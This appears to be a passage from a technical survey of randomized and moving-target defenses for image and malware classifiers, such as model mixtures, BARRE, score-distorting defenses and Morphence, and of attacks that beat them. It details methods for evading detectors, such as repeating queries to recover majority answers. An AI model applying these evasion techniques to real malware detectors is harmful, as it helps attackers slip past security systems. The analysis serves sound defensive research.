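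In a drawing that illustrates the idea, attackers can push eight points across the decision boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. An even mixture leaves two of the original attacks intact, halves the success rate of the other six, and creates three new attacks that work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

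They then tested a two-model mixture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The main model was adversarially trained and answered 80 percent of the queries. The other was trained in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made for the main one. Under attack, the mixture was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a single adversarially trained model. On unaltered photographs, the mixture was slightly less accurate, at 80 percent compared with 83 percent.

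The attacker in that test tries to increase the two models' average loss, a measure of how far their outputs are from the correct answer. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that this can fail even when a successful attack is easy to find. For example, an input might sit at the center of a map where model A errs at any point more than 0.8 to the east, and model B errs at any point more than 0.8 to the north. The attacker can move the input by a distance of 1, so moving it due east makes A err, and moving it due north makes B err. But an attacker who tries to increase the average loss moves it northeast, to about 0.7 east and 0.7 north, where both models are still correct.

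Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that considers the models one at a time and keeps a change to the input only if it does not raise the mixture's expected accuracy. When they rebuilt the defense with ResNet-20 networks, the older attack left the mixture with 61.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new one cut this to 40.7 percent. The adversarially trained network had 45.7 percent on its own, so the mixture was worse than its better member. The same was true for the other four kinds of network they tried on CIFAR-10, and on three other image datasets.

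A simple calculation confirms that the older figure was too high. The main network in the mixture answered about 90 percent of the queries, and an attacker could fool it on 54 percent of the images. An attacker who targeted only this network would cause errors at least 0.9 × 54 = 49 percent of the time, so the mixture's true accuracy under attack could not have been above 51 percent.

The two-model theorem explains why the design was unpromising. The second network had no protection against attacks aimed at it, so its adversarial risk was 1, while the main network's was about 0.54. Mixing could help only if d were above 0.46, which would mean that no single change fools both networks on about 84 percent of the images where the main network is vulnerable. Even then, the best mix would use each network for half the queries.

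Another of their tests has more direct consequences for MTDeep and StratDef. It used three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was right about 87 percent of the time on adversarial examples made for the others, so transfer between them was low. But the new attack reduced the accuracy of an equal mixture of the three to 14.9 percent, fooling more than two and a half of the networks at once on average. Low transfer between models therefore doesn't mean that a shared weakness is hard to find. The usual tests, which try an example made for one model on the rest, can miss changes that an attacker finds by targeting all the models together.

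Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper introduces BARRE, a method for building mixtures that trains each new network on adversarial examples made for the whole mixture so far, including the new network itself. All the networks then stay fairly robust, and their weaknesses overlap less. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the stronger attack.

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 41.99% | 48.72% |
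| Mixture of separately trained networks | 45.77% | 51.43% |
| BARRE mixture | 47.35% | 52.13% |

The mixtures have five networks for ResNet-20 and four for ResNet-18, and they improve on a single network by only three to five percentage points. Most of that gain comes from the separately trained networks, which differ only in their random starting points. With four ResNet-18 networks, BARRE performed almost the same as a deterministic ensemble that runs all four on every image, which reached 52.15 percent. The main advantage of the random draw over that ensemble is that it needs a quarter of the computing.

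### When a deterministic classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, explain much of the theoretical disagreement using what they call the matching penny gap. The name comes from the game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For a given input, the gap is the total probability of all the models the attacker can fool individually, minus the largest total probability of models the attacker can fool with a single change. The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of its models' risks minus the average gap.

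In the two-model example, the average risk is 0.52. The gap is one half on a fifth of the inputs, or 0.10 on average, so the mixture's risk is again 0.42. In an extreme case with infinitely many models, each fooled by a different change, every model can have a risk of 1 while the mixture has a risk of 0. At the other extreme, models with parallel decision boundaries have no gap. If the attacker can fool two of these models separately, the attacker can also fool both with the same change, so a mixture never has a lower risk than the best single model.

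These comparisons are only with the models in the pool. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes, some deterministic classifier, not necessarily one in the pool, always does at least as well as the mixture. For a mixture of malware detectors, that classifier takes a vote among the detectors. Suppose each query goes to one of two detectors with equal probability. One deterministic system could flag a file if either detector flags it, and another could flag it only if both do. The adversarial risk of the random draw is exactly the average of these two systems' risks, so if the draw has a risk of 0.42, at least one of the systems has a risk of 0.42 or less.

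The argument works for any number of models. With M equally likely detectors, there are M voting rules, requiring anywhere from one flag to M flags. The average risk of these rules equals the risk of the random draw, so the best rule is at least as good as the draw. A defender can test all M rules and keep the best.

The voting result does not contradict the proof by Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker is penalized for making changes, while the attacker in the voting result can make any change within the allowed size without penalty. Whether a mixture does better also depends on which single classifiers it is compared with. In one of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' examples, no classifier with a straight boundary has a risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two such classifiers has a risk of 1/4. A vote can match the mixture's risk, but its boundary is not straight.

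The voting result applies directly to two-class malware detectors. If the attacker knows the models and can change files freely, drawing a model at random cannot have a lower adversarial risk than the best vote. A random draw must therefore offer some other advantage, such as needing less computation or making the system harder to probe.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, remove randomness from a classifier with a related method. They fix a set of random draws in advance and answer every query with the majority vote over those draws. They prove that this preserves the classifier's robustness, and it improved robustness when they applied it to an existing randomized defense for images.

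With three or more classes, a randomized classifier can have a lower risk than any deterministic one. Suppose three inputs, X, Y and Z, are equally common and belong to different classes. For each pair, an attacker can change both inputs into the same altered input. A deterministic classifier gives each of the three altered inputs a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two originals. An original input is safe only if both of the altered inputs it can become are given its class, and this can be true of at most one of the three. The risk is therefore at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can choose evenly between the two possible classes for each altered input. The attacker then succeeds half the time on every original input, so the risk is 1/2.

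The example needs three inputs that all conflict with one another. Inputs of the same class do not conflict, so the example cannot arise with only two classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study such patterns of conflict in general. They identify three structural conditions that the data must meet before randomness can lower the best achievable risk, and construct several cases in which it lowers the risk significantly. Their analysis covers data with separate, countable inputs and leaves open whether real image collections have enough of these conflicts to matter.

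### Attackers who face costs or have to learn the classifier

Under adversarial risk, an attacker loses nothing by making a bigger change or by failing. Real attackers often do lose something, in which case randomness can help even with two classes. Lisý et al. (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, studied detectors that raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Using data from a network intrusion detection system, they found that drawing the threshold at random pushes a rational attacker towards less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected cost.

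Suppose an attacker earns v from an attack at intensity v if it goes unnoticed and nothing if the detector catches it. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the attacker operates at 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 limits the attacker to 0.3 but causes more false alarms. The defender can also limit the attacker to 0.3 by using the lower threshold slightly more than 40 percent of the time and the higher one otherwise. The attacker now earns less than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average by attacking at 0.5, and so prefers to attack at 0.3, which neither threshold catches. The extra false alarms occur only while the lower threshold is in use.

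Measured by adversarial risk, this defense would appear to have no benefit. Detectors that differ only in their threshold have no matching penny gap, because the change that lowers the score most is the best attack on all of them. The defense helps only because the attacker has to weigh a larger gain against a greater chance of detection. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) later separated learning from decision-making explicitly. The defender uses learning to infer what attackers want, then optimizes the decisions, which may be random, within the limits of daily operation.

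An attacker may also have to discover the classifier through queries before evading it. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (2014), Vorobeychik and Li extend Lowd and Meek's work on this kind of reverse engineering and ask how a defender should randomize against it. They find that a defender with two classifiers should either draw them with equal probability or not randomize at all. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that this result resembles the two-model theorem.

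An even split helps when the two classifiers disagree on an input. If one of them answers 90 percent of the queries, an attacker who repeats the input soon sees that its answer is more common, and can map its boundary almost as if it were alone. With an even split, neither answer is more common, although the attacker can still infer from the disagreement that the input lies between the two boundaries.

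## Finding a decision boundary when the answers vary

Choosing the responding model at random can slow down an attacker who has to find the decision boundary by sending queries, even if it does not lower adversarial risk. Binary search and similar methods treat every answer as true of the whole classifier, but under a dynamic defense an answer may reflect only the model that gave it.

### What a few wrong answers do to a search

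Suppose a detector gives a wrong answer to 5 percent of queries, at random, where "wrong" means different from its most frequent answer to that input. A ten-step binary search gets every step right with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. For a twenty-step search, the probability is about 36 percent. Adding steps should make the result more precise, but it also makes an error more likely.

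Errors early in the search affect the result most. In the earlier search for a boundary at 0.3, a wrong answer to the first query gives a result of about 0.5, while a wrong answer to the tenth shifts the result by only about 0.001. Some of the 40 percent of searches that contain an error therefore still end close to the boundary.

### Repetition recovers the majority answer

An attacker who doubts an answer can submit the same input several times and use the most common answer. If the defense makes an independent draw for each submission, a few repeats are enough to make the search work again in this example.

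| Submissions per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all ten steps are right | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 93% | 30 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 99% | 50 |

The number of repeats depends on how large the majority is. Let the most common answer have probability 1/2 + γ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, says that a vote over n submissions comes out wrong with a probability of at most e^(−2nγ²). To bring this below a chosen level δ, the attacker needs about

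n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

submissions.

| Probability of the majority answer | γ | Submissions for δ = 0.01 | Submissions for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | 26 | 39 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 231 | 346 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 920 | about 1,380 |

The formula overestimates how many submissions are needed. For δ = 0.01, an exact calculation gives 13 for the first row and about 540 for the last. The formula still shows that making the vote ten times less likely to be wrong takes only 50% more submissions, whereas halving γ quadruples the number.

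A boundary search moves toward the inputs whose most common answer takes the most queries to determine. The boundary of a randomized classifier is where its most common answer changes, so the majority's margin γ is small on either side of it. If the randomness is smooth, such as noise added to the input, γ shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Each time the attacker halves that distance, determining the next most common answer takes about four times as many queries. Against a fixed classifier, halving the distance takes one more query.

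### Where a pool's answers vary

With a pool of models, the majority changes in steps. For example, three detectors might be equally likely to answer and have boundaries at 0.30, 0.34 and 0.45.

| Value sent | Detectors that flag it | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | None | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.34 | One | 1/3 |
| 0.34 to 0.45 | Two | 2/3 |
| Above 0.45 | All three | 1 |

The answers vary only between 0.30 and 0.45, where the detectors disagree. A ten-step binary search starts with 0.5 and 0.25, which need only one query each because all three detectors agree on them. The other eight steps fall between 0.30 and 0.45, where γ is 1/6 and the formula gives 83 queries per step. The search therefore takes 666 queries instead of 10.

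If the attacker can make enough repeated queries, the search converges on 0.34, the boundary of a majority vote among the three detectors, because repetition in effect turns the random draw back into a vote. The random draw makes the search about 67 times longer, but the boundary stays as fixed as a single detector's as long as the pool and its proportions don't change.

An attacker may not need to search the strip. A value just below 0.34 passes two times in three, but any value below 0.30 always passes, so the attacker can avoid the randomness by accepting a slightly larger alteration. The same applies to an even split between two models. Where the models disagree, γ is zero and no number of repeats produces a majority, but the attacker can still look for inputs that both models pass.

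A pool of models disrupts a boundary search more when its models disagree more. In Rashid and Such's test of StratDef, answers to repeated inputs varied by only a few percent on average. The models probably disagree more on an attacker's queries, which cluster near the decision boundaries, but most inputs in such a system get the same answer on the first query as on later ones.

### An attack designed for random answers

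Until 2021, the leading attacks that rely only on labels assumed that a classifier always gives the same input the same label. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) showed in *PopSkipJump* how easily this assumption can ruin an attack. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and replaced a small share of the labels it returned with random ones. They then compared HopSkipJump, an efficient label-only attack, with PopSkipJump, their version for classifiers with random answers, by measuring how far from each original image each attack found the boundary. A larger distance means the attacker has to alter the image more.

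| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with each query sent three times | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Changing 5 percent of the labels more than tripled the median distance that HopSkipJump found. For the boundary attack, an older method, the median distance grew to 34 times its original value. Sending each query three times largely restored HopSkipJump's performance at that rate but did not help the boundary attack.

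PopSkipJump wastes fewer queries on repetition by adjusting the number of repeats, since some inputs need many more than others. It estimates both the position of the boundary and the amount of noise around it, and updates both estimates after every answer. It then uses the noise estimate to calculate how many queries it needs to match HopSkipJump's accuracy on a noiseless classifier. On MNIST, the median number of queries rose from 14,270 with no noise to 17,856 with 5 percent of labels replaced. At that noise level, sending every HopSkipJump query three times took about 42,000 queries and gave a slightly worse result.

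The increase is modest because noise affects the two parts of the attack differently. One wrong answer can make a binary search fail, but the attack spends most of its queries estimating which way the boundary faces by averaging many answers. If a share ν of the answers is wrong in a two-class problem, the formulas in *PopSkipJump* imply that the averaging needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many queries for the same accuracy. That is 1.2 times as many at 5 percent, 4 times at 25 percent and 100 times at 45 percent. Since 1 − 2ν equals 2γ, this is the same inverse-square rule as in the repetition formula.

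Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also attacked several published defenses that randomize a single network. One switches off a random part of the network for each query, another adds noise to the image, and a third crops and resizes it at random. On 500 MNIST images and 500 from CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found adversarial images about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump found against the same networks without a defense. They concluded that the defenses offered almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks.

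"Robustness" here means the distance the attack reached, not the number of queries it used. At high noise levels, an attack could take a million queries, and the researchers acknowledge that noise can raise the number by orders of magnitude. A defense that fails against unlimited queries may still be useful if each query costs the attacker money or might expose an account.

The experiments also don't show how robust a pool of separately trained models would be. Averaging away the noise in a randomized network gives back something close to the original network, which is probably why the attack did as well as before. With a pool, averaging the answers gives the majority vote. The attacker can expect to find the vote's boundary, but it may lie farther from ordinary inputs than the individual models' boundaries, which would make the vote more robust than those models.

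### When the pool changes during the search

PopSkipJump and the repetition formula both assume that repeated queries are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention changing classifiers as one reason answers might vary, but their definition of a probabilistic classifier rules out any change in the distribution, and they did not test a changing classifier.

A trigger that replaces the pool breaks this assumption. In the simplest case, it spoils a single vote. Suppose the attacker sends an input 26 times, and the old pool passes it with probability 0.8. If a new pool that passes it with probability 0.2 takes over halfway through, the attacker can expect about 13 passes and 13 flags, so the vote is equally likely to go either way.

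Outdated answers from earlier steps cause more lasting errors. Suppose the search for the three detectors' majority boundary has narrowed the range to 0.3125–0.375 when the defender replaces them. If the new majority boundary is at 0.20, the new pool will tend to flag every remaining query. The search then closes in on 0.3125, which the new pool also flags. Repeating each query more times only makes the attacker more confident in the wrong result.

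If the new boundary is at 0.60 instead, the search ends near 0.375. The input still passes, though the attacker has altered it more than necessary. Replacing the pool therefore stops this attacker only if the new models are stricter about the kind of input the search was approaching. Attackers could also protect themselves by giving old answers less weight, but each estimate would then be noisier because it would rest on fewer answers.

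Random answers and replacement can reinforce each other. The search against the three detectors takes 10 queries without randomness and 666 with it, so a defense that replaces its pool after 500 queries would interrupt only the search with randomness. PopSkipJump's 17,856 queries per image would leave even more time for a replacement. This is a prediction from the query counts, since none of the PopSkipJump experiments included a replacement.

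### Defenses that disturb the scores

Attackers who see scores as well as labels have an easier task, because a drop in the correct class's score shows that an alteration is working before the label changes. The Square Attack, a widely used example, tries random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that lower this score. Such attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, compared with thousands for attacks that use only labels. Several recent defenses are therefore designed to make the scores misleading.

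*Divergent Twins Fencing* (Farshadfar, Sadeghzadeh Mesgar and Jalili, 2025) varies the answers by alternating between two models. The second starts as a copy of the first. Further training keeps it accurate on ordinary images but pushes its outputs on slightly altered images away from the first model's. An attacker who compares an image's scores before and after a small change may then be comparing the outputs of two different models.

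For example, suppose the first model's score for the correct class is 0.900, and an alteration of size 0.01 would lower it to 0.899. The slope is −0.1, so the alteration helps the attacker. If the second model scores the altered query at 0.905 instead, the attacker calculates a slope of +0.5, which has the wrong sign and five times the correct magnitude. Smaller steps make the error worse, because the gap between the two models' scores does not shrink with the step.

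Here too, the attacker can repeat queries and average enough answers at both points to obtain the slope of the two models' average score. Farshadfar and colleagues intend to vary the share of queries that each model answers over time, which would keep the average from settling. But an alteration that lowers both models' scores also lowers their average, whatever the shares.

Three defenses from 2026 keep a single model and change only the scores it reports. They never change the label, so an attacker who uses only labels can ignore them. One makes a new random change to the scores for every query, while the other two always change the scores for a given input in the same way.

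A network computes raw outputs, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random positive factor m before the conversion, with a new m for each query. This raises the ratio between any two classes' probabilities to the power m. If the true probabilities for two classes are 60 and 40 percent, the user sees 55 and 45 when m is 0.5, 69 and 31 when m is 2, and 98 and 2 when m is 10. The order of the classes never changes, but an attacker who alters an input and sees a lower score cannot tell whether the alteration worked or m was small.

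The Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-18 network on every CIFAR-10 image in Dashtbani and colleagues' test. With random scaling, the attack's success rate fell to 60 percent when m ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 43 percent when m ranged up to 1,000. They then tested attackers who send each image several times and average the scores. The table compares these attackers' success rates against random scaling and against an older defense that adds random noise to the image.

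| Answers averaged at each step | Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | Noise added to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 57% |
| 10 | 55% | 43% | 83% |
| 25 | 62% | 76% | 97% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% | 84% |

Averaging roughly doubled the success rate against random scaling. Drawing factors from the wide range worked better against ten repeats, perhaps because fewer than 1 percent of those factors are below 10, and larger factors push most scores so close to 0 or 100 percent that they reveal little. The first two rows come from a separate test with more images, which may explain part of the jump at 25. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough repeats could remove the effect of the randomness, though this would take many more queries.

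A defense without randomness is not necessarily safer. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 example, bends the reported score into a wave so that an attacker who follows it downhill gets stuck in a trough. The Square Attack succeeded on 46 percent of images against AAA, while a modified attack that changed direction whenever it stopped making progress succeeded on 81 percent.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found the same weakness in AAA and designed a replacement. Their defense changes the reported margin, the gap between the scores of the top class and the runner-up. An attack succeeds when the true margin falls below zero. The defense divides the possible margins into narrow, alternating bands. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in one set of bands and rises in the other. With the settings they tested, an attacker might see the following values.

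| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.90 |
| 2.8 | 0.96 |
| 2.7 | 3.69 |
| 2.6 | 1.02 |

An attacker who accepts only lower reported margins moves from 3.0 to 2.8 and then gets stuck. The next two alterations are closer to success but look worse, as would any other with a true margin between 2.8 and zero. The attacker could escape only with a change large enough to flip the label in one step. Reversing the direction of the search does not help, because the two rules then swap roles.

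Fu and colleagues derive a limit on this attacker's chances for an idealized version that picks one of the two rules at random. Suppose the true margin starts at 6 or more, a single step can lower it by less than 0.5, and the two rules are equally likely. The attacker then has at most a 1/2¹¹ chance of succeeding, or about 1 in 2,000, even with unlimited queries. The limit does not cover attackers who will accept a worse-looking result.

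The experiments included such attackers. Fu and colleagues ran four versions of the Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 2,500 queries for each. The table shows how often three networks remained correct under the ordinary version and under simulated annealing, in which the attacker sometimes accepts a change that seems to make the attack worse. Simulated annealing was the most effective of the four against their defense.

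| Network | No defense, ordinary attack | No defense, annealing | Dashed Line Defense, ordinary attack | Dashed Line Defense, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 58.1% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 61.5% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 78.0% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The defense's worst case was better than that of AAA or added noise, but the two annealing columns are only three to five percentage points apart. The most effective attack tested was weak, and it did almost as badly against undefended networks. The defense's strong result therefore depends on attackers not finding a better way to cope with misleading margins.

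Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also use a fixed distortion. For each image, their defense calculates which direction of change would lower the true score most, then adjusts the reported probabilities to point the attacker in a different direction. They argue that averaging removes random variation but not an error that is the same every time.

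On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction exposed to the attacker differed from the true direction by an average of about 25 to 28 degrees. A step that is 27 degrees off course still makes cos 27°, or 89 percent, of the possible progress. For an attacker who tries random changes and keeps those that seem to help, the paper's analysis implies that at least about 27/180, or 15 percent, of the attacker's decisions would be wrong when the changes are small. That is three times the error rate in the binary search example, and repetition cannot reduce it.

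Javeri and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a vision transformer to test one attacker who averages ten answers and another who reverses direction when stuck. They report worst-case success rates of 30.1 percent for their defense, 36.2 percent for random scaling and 40.5 percent for AAA. The 30.1 percent figure leaves out the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded 33.8 percent of the time against the same network in their main experiment. Including it reduces their defense's advantage over random scaling to between two and three percentage points. The result does support their point about averaging, since the attacker who averaged succeeded 24.0 percent of the time against their defense, less often than the ordinary attack.

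### A new draw for every query, or one for each input

Fu and colleagues considered a version of their defense that picks one of its two rules at random for every query. It did about as well as the fixed version in their experiments, but none of their attackers repeated queries. They rejected the random version because an attacker who repeats an input soon sees both possible margins, and the larger one always follows the true margin. They estimate that seeing both takes five queries on average when the rules are equally likely. The correct average is three, because each query after the first has an even chance of showing the other margin, so their objection is stronger than their estimate suggests.

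Research on model copying has led to the same conclusion. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) protects a classifier against attackers who train a copy on its reported probabilities. It distorts the probabilities to harm the copy, but limits the distortion for each input so that the top label never changes. In the paper's tests, copies lost 13 to 30 percentage points of accuracy, while the original classifier lost none. An attacker who trained only on the labels could still make as good a copy as before.

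Ullah and Khojasteh argue that any defense that uses new randomness for each query is "invertible by repetition". Their distortion depends only on the input, so an attacker who repeats a query gets the same numbers and learns nothing new. In an optional version that ignores the limit for some inputs, they choose those inputs once, with a fixed seed. The system then makes the same mistakes every time, but they consider this arguably better for a public service than inconsistent answers.

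The argument is convincing for copying a classifier, where the attacker needs accurate information about many inputs and gains little from a few permanent errors. But an attacker trying to evade the classifier may need only one permanent error, because an input that succeeds once keeps succeeding.

Fixing the draw for each input may not hide the majority answer for long either. An attacker can query slightly different versions of an input. If each version gets its own draw, these queries work as repeats, and the repetition formula applies as long as the majority answer is the same for all of them. Kariyappa and colleagues' hash prevents this by giving similar inputs the same draw. But then a single model answers every query in that neighborhood, and the attacker can search for that model's boundary as if it were the only one in the pool.

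Keeping a random draw fixed therefore helps against evasion only if the defender makes a new one before the attacker can finish a search or make much use of an input that evades the classifier.

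## Hybrid defenses: the same answer until the models are replaced

A hybrid defense re-randomizes by replacing whole models. The best-known design, *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021), builds pools of image classifiers from a single base model and switches to a new pool after a set number of queries.

### How Morphence makes and replaces a pool

Morphence starts with an accurate base model and makes n altered copies of it, which Amich and Eshete call students.

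1. The system adds a random number to every weight in each copy. The numbers come from a Laplace distribution with scale λ, in which half of all draws lie within 0.69λ of zero and a few lie much further out.
2. It retrains each copy on its own version of the training images, for example with the images shifted or rotated. If a copy remains much less accurate than the base model, the system makes it again with less noise.
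3. It trains p of the n students on adversarial examples as well. The others skip this step because adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images.
4. For each query, every student computes an answer, and the system returns the answer of the most confident one.
5. After Q_max queries, the system discards the pool and switches to one that it has prepared in advance.

The students have to differ from one another but stay accurate. More noise makes them differ more, but past some point retraining can no longer restore their accuracy. No formula gives that point, so the defender has to find it by trial and error.

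Amich and Eshete tested the design on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, with ten students in each pool. Five students in each MNIST pool and eight or nine in each CIFAR-10 pool had adversarial training. They set Q_max to 1,000, so the 5,000 test images were divided among five pools.

### Random construction, repeatable answers

Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 3, and a pool of three students responds as follows.

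| Student | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 72% |
| B | 8 | 91% |
| C | 3 | 84% |

Morphence answers "8" because B is the most confident. If the attacker sends the same image again, the students repeat their calculations and the answer is "8" again. Formally, P_t(y|x) is 0 or 1 until the pool changes.

Amich and Eshete argue that the noise in the first step denies the attacker a fixed target that repeats its predictions. But the system adds noise only while building a pool. Once the pool is in use, the students and the selection rule together act as one large fixed classifier, so the attacker's queries get no random answers until the pool is replaced. Amich and Eshete acknowledge that an attacker could eventually work out which student answers which queries, which is why they replace the pool.

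Choosing by confidence can also fail when most students are right. In the table, two of the three students are right, so a majority vote would have returned "3". The attacker only has to make one student more confident in a wrong answer than any other student is in the right one.

Amich and colleagues found this when they tested the original Morphence with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that most increases a model's error. Eight or nine of the ten students in each CIFAR-10 pool had adversarial training, but the one or two without it supplied the predictions for almost all of the altered images. Accuracy fell to about 10 percent, the same as guessing among ten classes.

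### Old examples against new pools

If probing is no harder within an interval, the value of the defense depends on whether the attacker's examples still work after the switch. Amich and Eshete tested this with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates how to change an image by querying many random variations of it. They attacked only the first pool, then submitted the resulting images to the next four. Of the examples that had fooled the first pool, an average of about 87 percent failed on the later pools for MNIST, but only about 21 percent for CIFAR-10.

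An attacker can keep a stock of old examples and try each one on the new pool. If each CIFAR-10 example independently has a 79 percent chance of surviving, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of two still works. For MNIST, where each example has a 13 percent chance, the attacker would need five examples for an even chance and 17 for a 90 percent chance. The true chances are probably lower, because a new pool that defeats one example may well defeat similar ones.

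The MNIST percentage is probably based on few images, because SPSA fooled Morphence on only about 2 percent of the digits in the main experiment, or roughly 110 out of 5,000.

The test also does not show how many attacks would have failed because the pool changed partway through. With the settings Amich and Eshete list, 128 samples in each of ten steps, attacking one image takes roughly 1,280 queries. That is already more than the Q_max of 1,000, yet the first pool stayed in place throughout the attack. The experiment therefore measures only how a switch affects finished examples.

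### Why pools from one base model share weaknesses

The difference between 87 and 21 percent is largely due to transferability. Amich and Eshete measured what share of the examples that fooled one student also fooled another, averaged over all pairs in a pool. The table shows the results for pools of four students without adversarial training. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the one-step attack from the panda example.

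| Retraining data | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, SPSA | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images for every student | 88% | 52% | 95% | 84% |
| Differently transformed images | 80% | 40% | 86% | 78% |

Transforming the images helped, but most CIFAR-10 examples still transferred. The 78 percent for SPSA is close to the 79 percent of CIFAR-10 examples that still worked after the pool was replaced. The two tests used different settings, but the similarity makes sense because a student in the next pool is another noisy copy of the same base model, retrained on much the same images. There is little reason to expect it to differ more from the current students than they differ from one another.

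Adversarially training some of the students, but not all, made them more diverse. In pools of four, transferability was lowest with two adversarially trained students for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and it rose again when all four were adversarially trained. Adding more noise to the weights also generally reduced transferability, until the students became too inaccurate to use.

Part of the gap between the datasets comes from mistakes the models make even without an attack. The transferability measure counts every altered image that both students get wrong, including any they would have got wrong unaltered. The CIFAR-10 base model misclassified 16 percent of ordinary test images, compared with 0.3 percent for the MNIST model, and students made from the same base probably share many of those mistakes.

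### What the accuracy figures measure

Morphence's published accuracy figures look much stronger than the results of the renewal test. The table compares Morphence with a single undefended network and a single adversarially trained one. The CIFAR-10 pools have nine adversarially trained students. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest alteration to an input that changes a model's answer.

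| Dataset and attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 99.72% | 97.17% | 99.04% |
| MNIST, C&W | 0% | 0% | 97.75% |
| MNIST, C&W on a substitute model | 97.04% | 98.63% | 98.82% |
| MNIST, SPSA | 29.04% | 59.43% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 83.63% | 75.37% | 82.65% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 1.25% | 1.34% | 40.91% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W on a substitute model | 51.36% | 54.72% | 55.03% |
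| CIFAR-10, SPSA | 38.96% | 59.08% | 62.83% |

The jump from 0 to 97.75 percent on MNIST is misleading. Amich and Eshete describe C&W as a white-box attack, but against Morphence the attacker knew only the base model, which is never used to answer queries. The attack therefore tested whether examples made for the base model transfer to the students.

C&W examples generally transfer poorly between models, because the attack makes the smallest change that fools one model, which leaves the image barely across that model's decision boundary. When the researchers made C&W examples on a substitute model instead, even the undefended network classified 97.04 percent of the digits correctly. Morphence's 97.75 percent is barely higher, so most of its apparent gain comes from testing the examples on a different model from the one they were made on.

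SPSA gives a fairer comparison because it queried Morphence itself. Against this attack, Morphence beat adversarial training by 38 percentage points on MNIST and by fewer than four on CIFAR-10. Amich and Eshete compared Morphence only with single networks, so these gains combine the effect of having ten students with the effect of replacing them. The figures are also mainly of historical interest now, because they come from small convolutional networks from 2021.

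### The outlier detector in Morphence-2.0

In Morphence-2.0, Amich and colleagues address the problem of overconfident students by adding a detector that checks whether an input resembles the training data before any student model classifies it. Inputs that resemble the training data go to the most confident of the students trained without adversarial training, and other inputs go to the most confident of the adversarially trained students.

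The detector learns features from unlabeled images, sorts the training images into clusters and measures how far a new input lies from those clusters. The distance accounts for how much ordinary images vary along each feature. If they typically vary by 10 along one feature and by 1 along another, a shift of 5 is normal along the first but extreme along the second.

The defender sets the threshold at a percentile of the distances for ordinary images. At the 95th percentile, about one in twenty ordinary images should count as unusual. A lower threshold catches more altered images but sends more ordinary ones to the less accurate students. The table shows this trade-off on CIFAR-10.

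| Attack | Original Morphence | Version 2.0, 95th percentile | Version 2.0, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.65% | 83.34% | 79.44% |
| FGSM | 38.78% | 46.82% | 46.82% |
| PGD | 10.28% | 28.19% | 52.04% |
| SPSA | 62.83% | 70.06% | 75.13% |

The PGD results closely track how the detector routed the images. At the 95th percentile, it sent 44 percent of the PGD images to adversarially trained students, and at the 90th percentile it sent all of them. On MNIST, the detector perfectly separated ordinary images from FGSM and PGD images, and accuracy under PGD rose from 58 to 94 percent.

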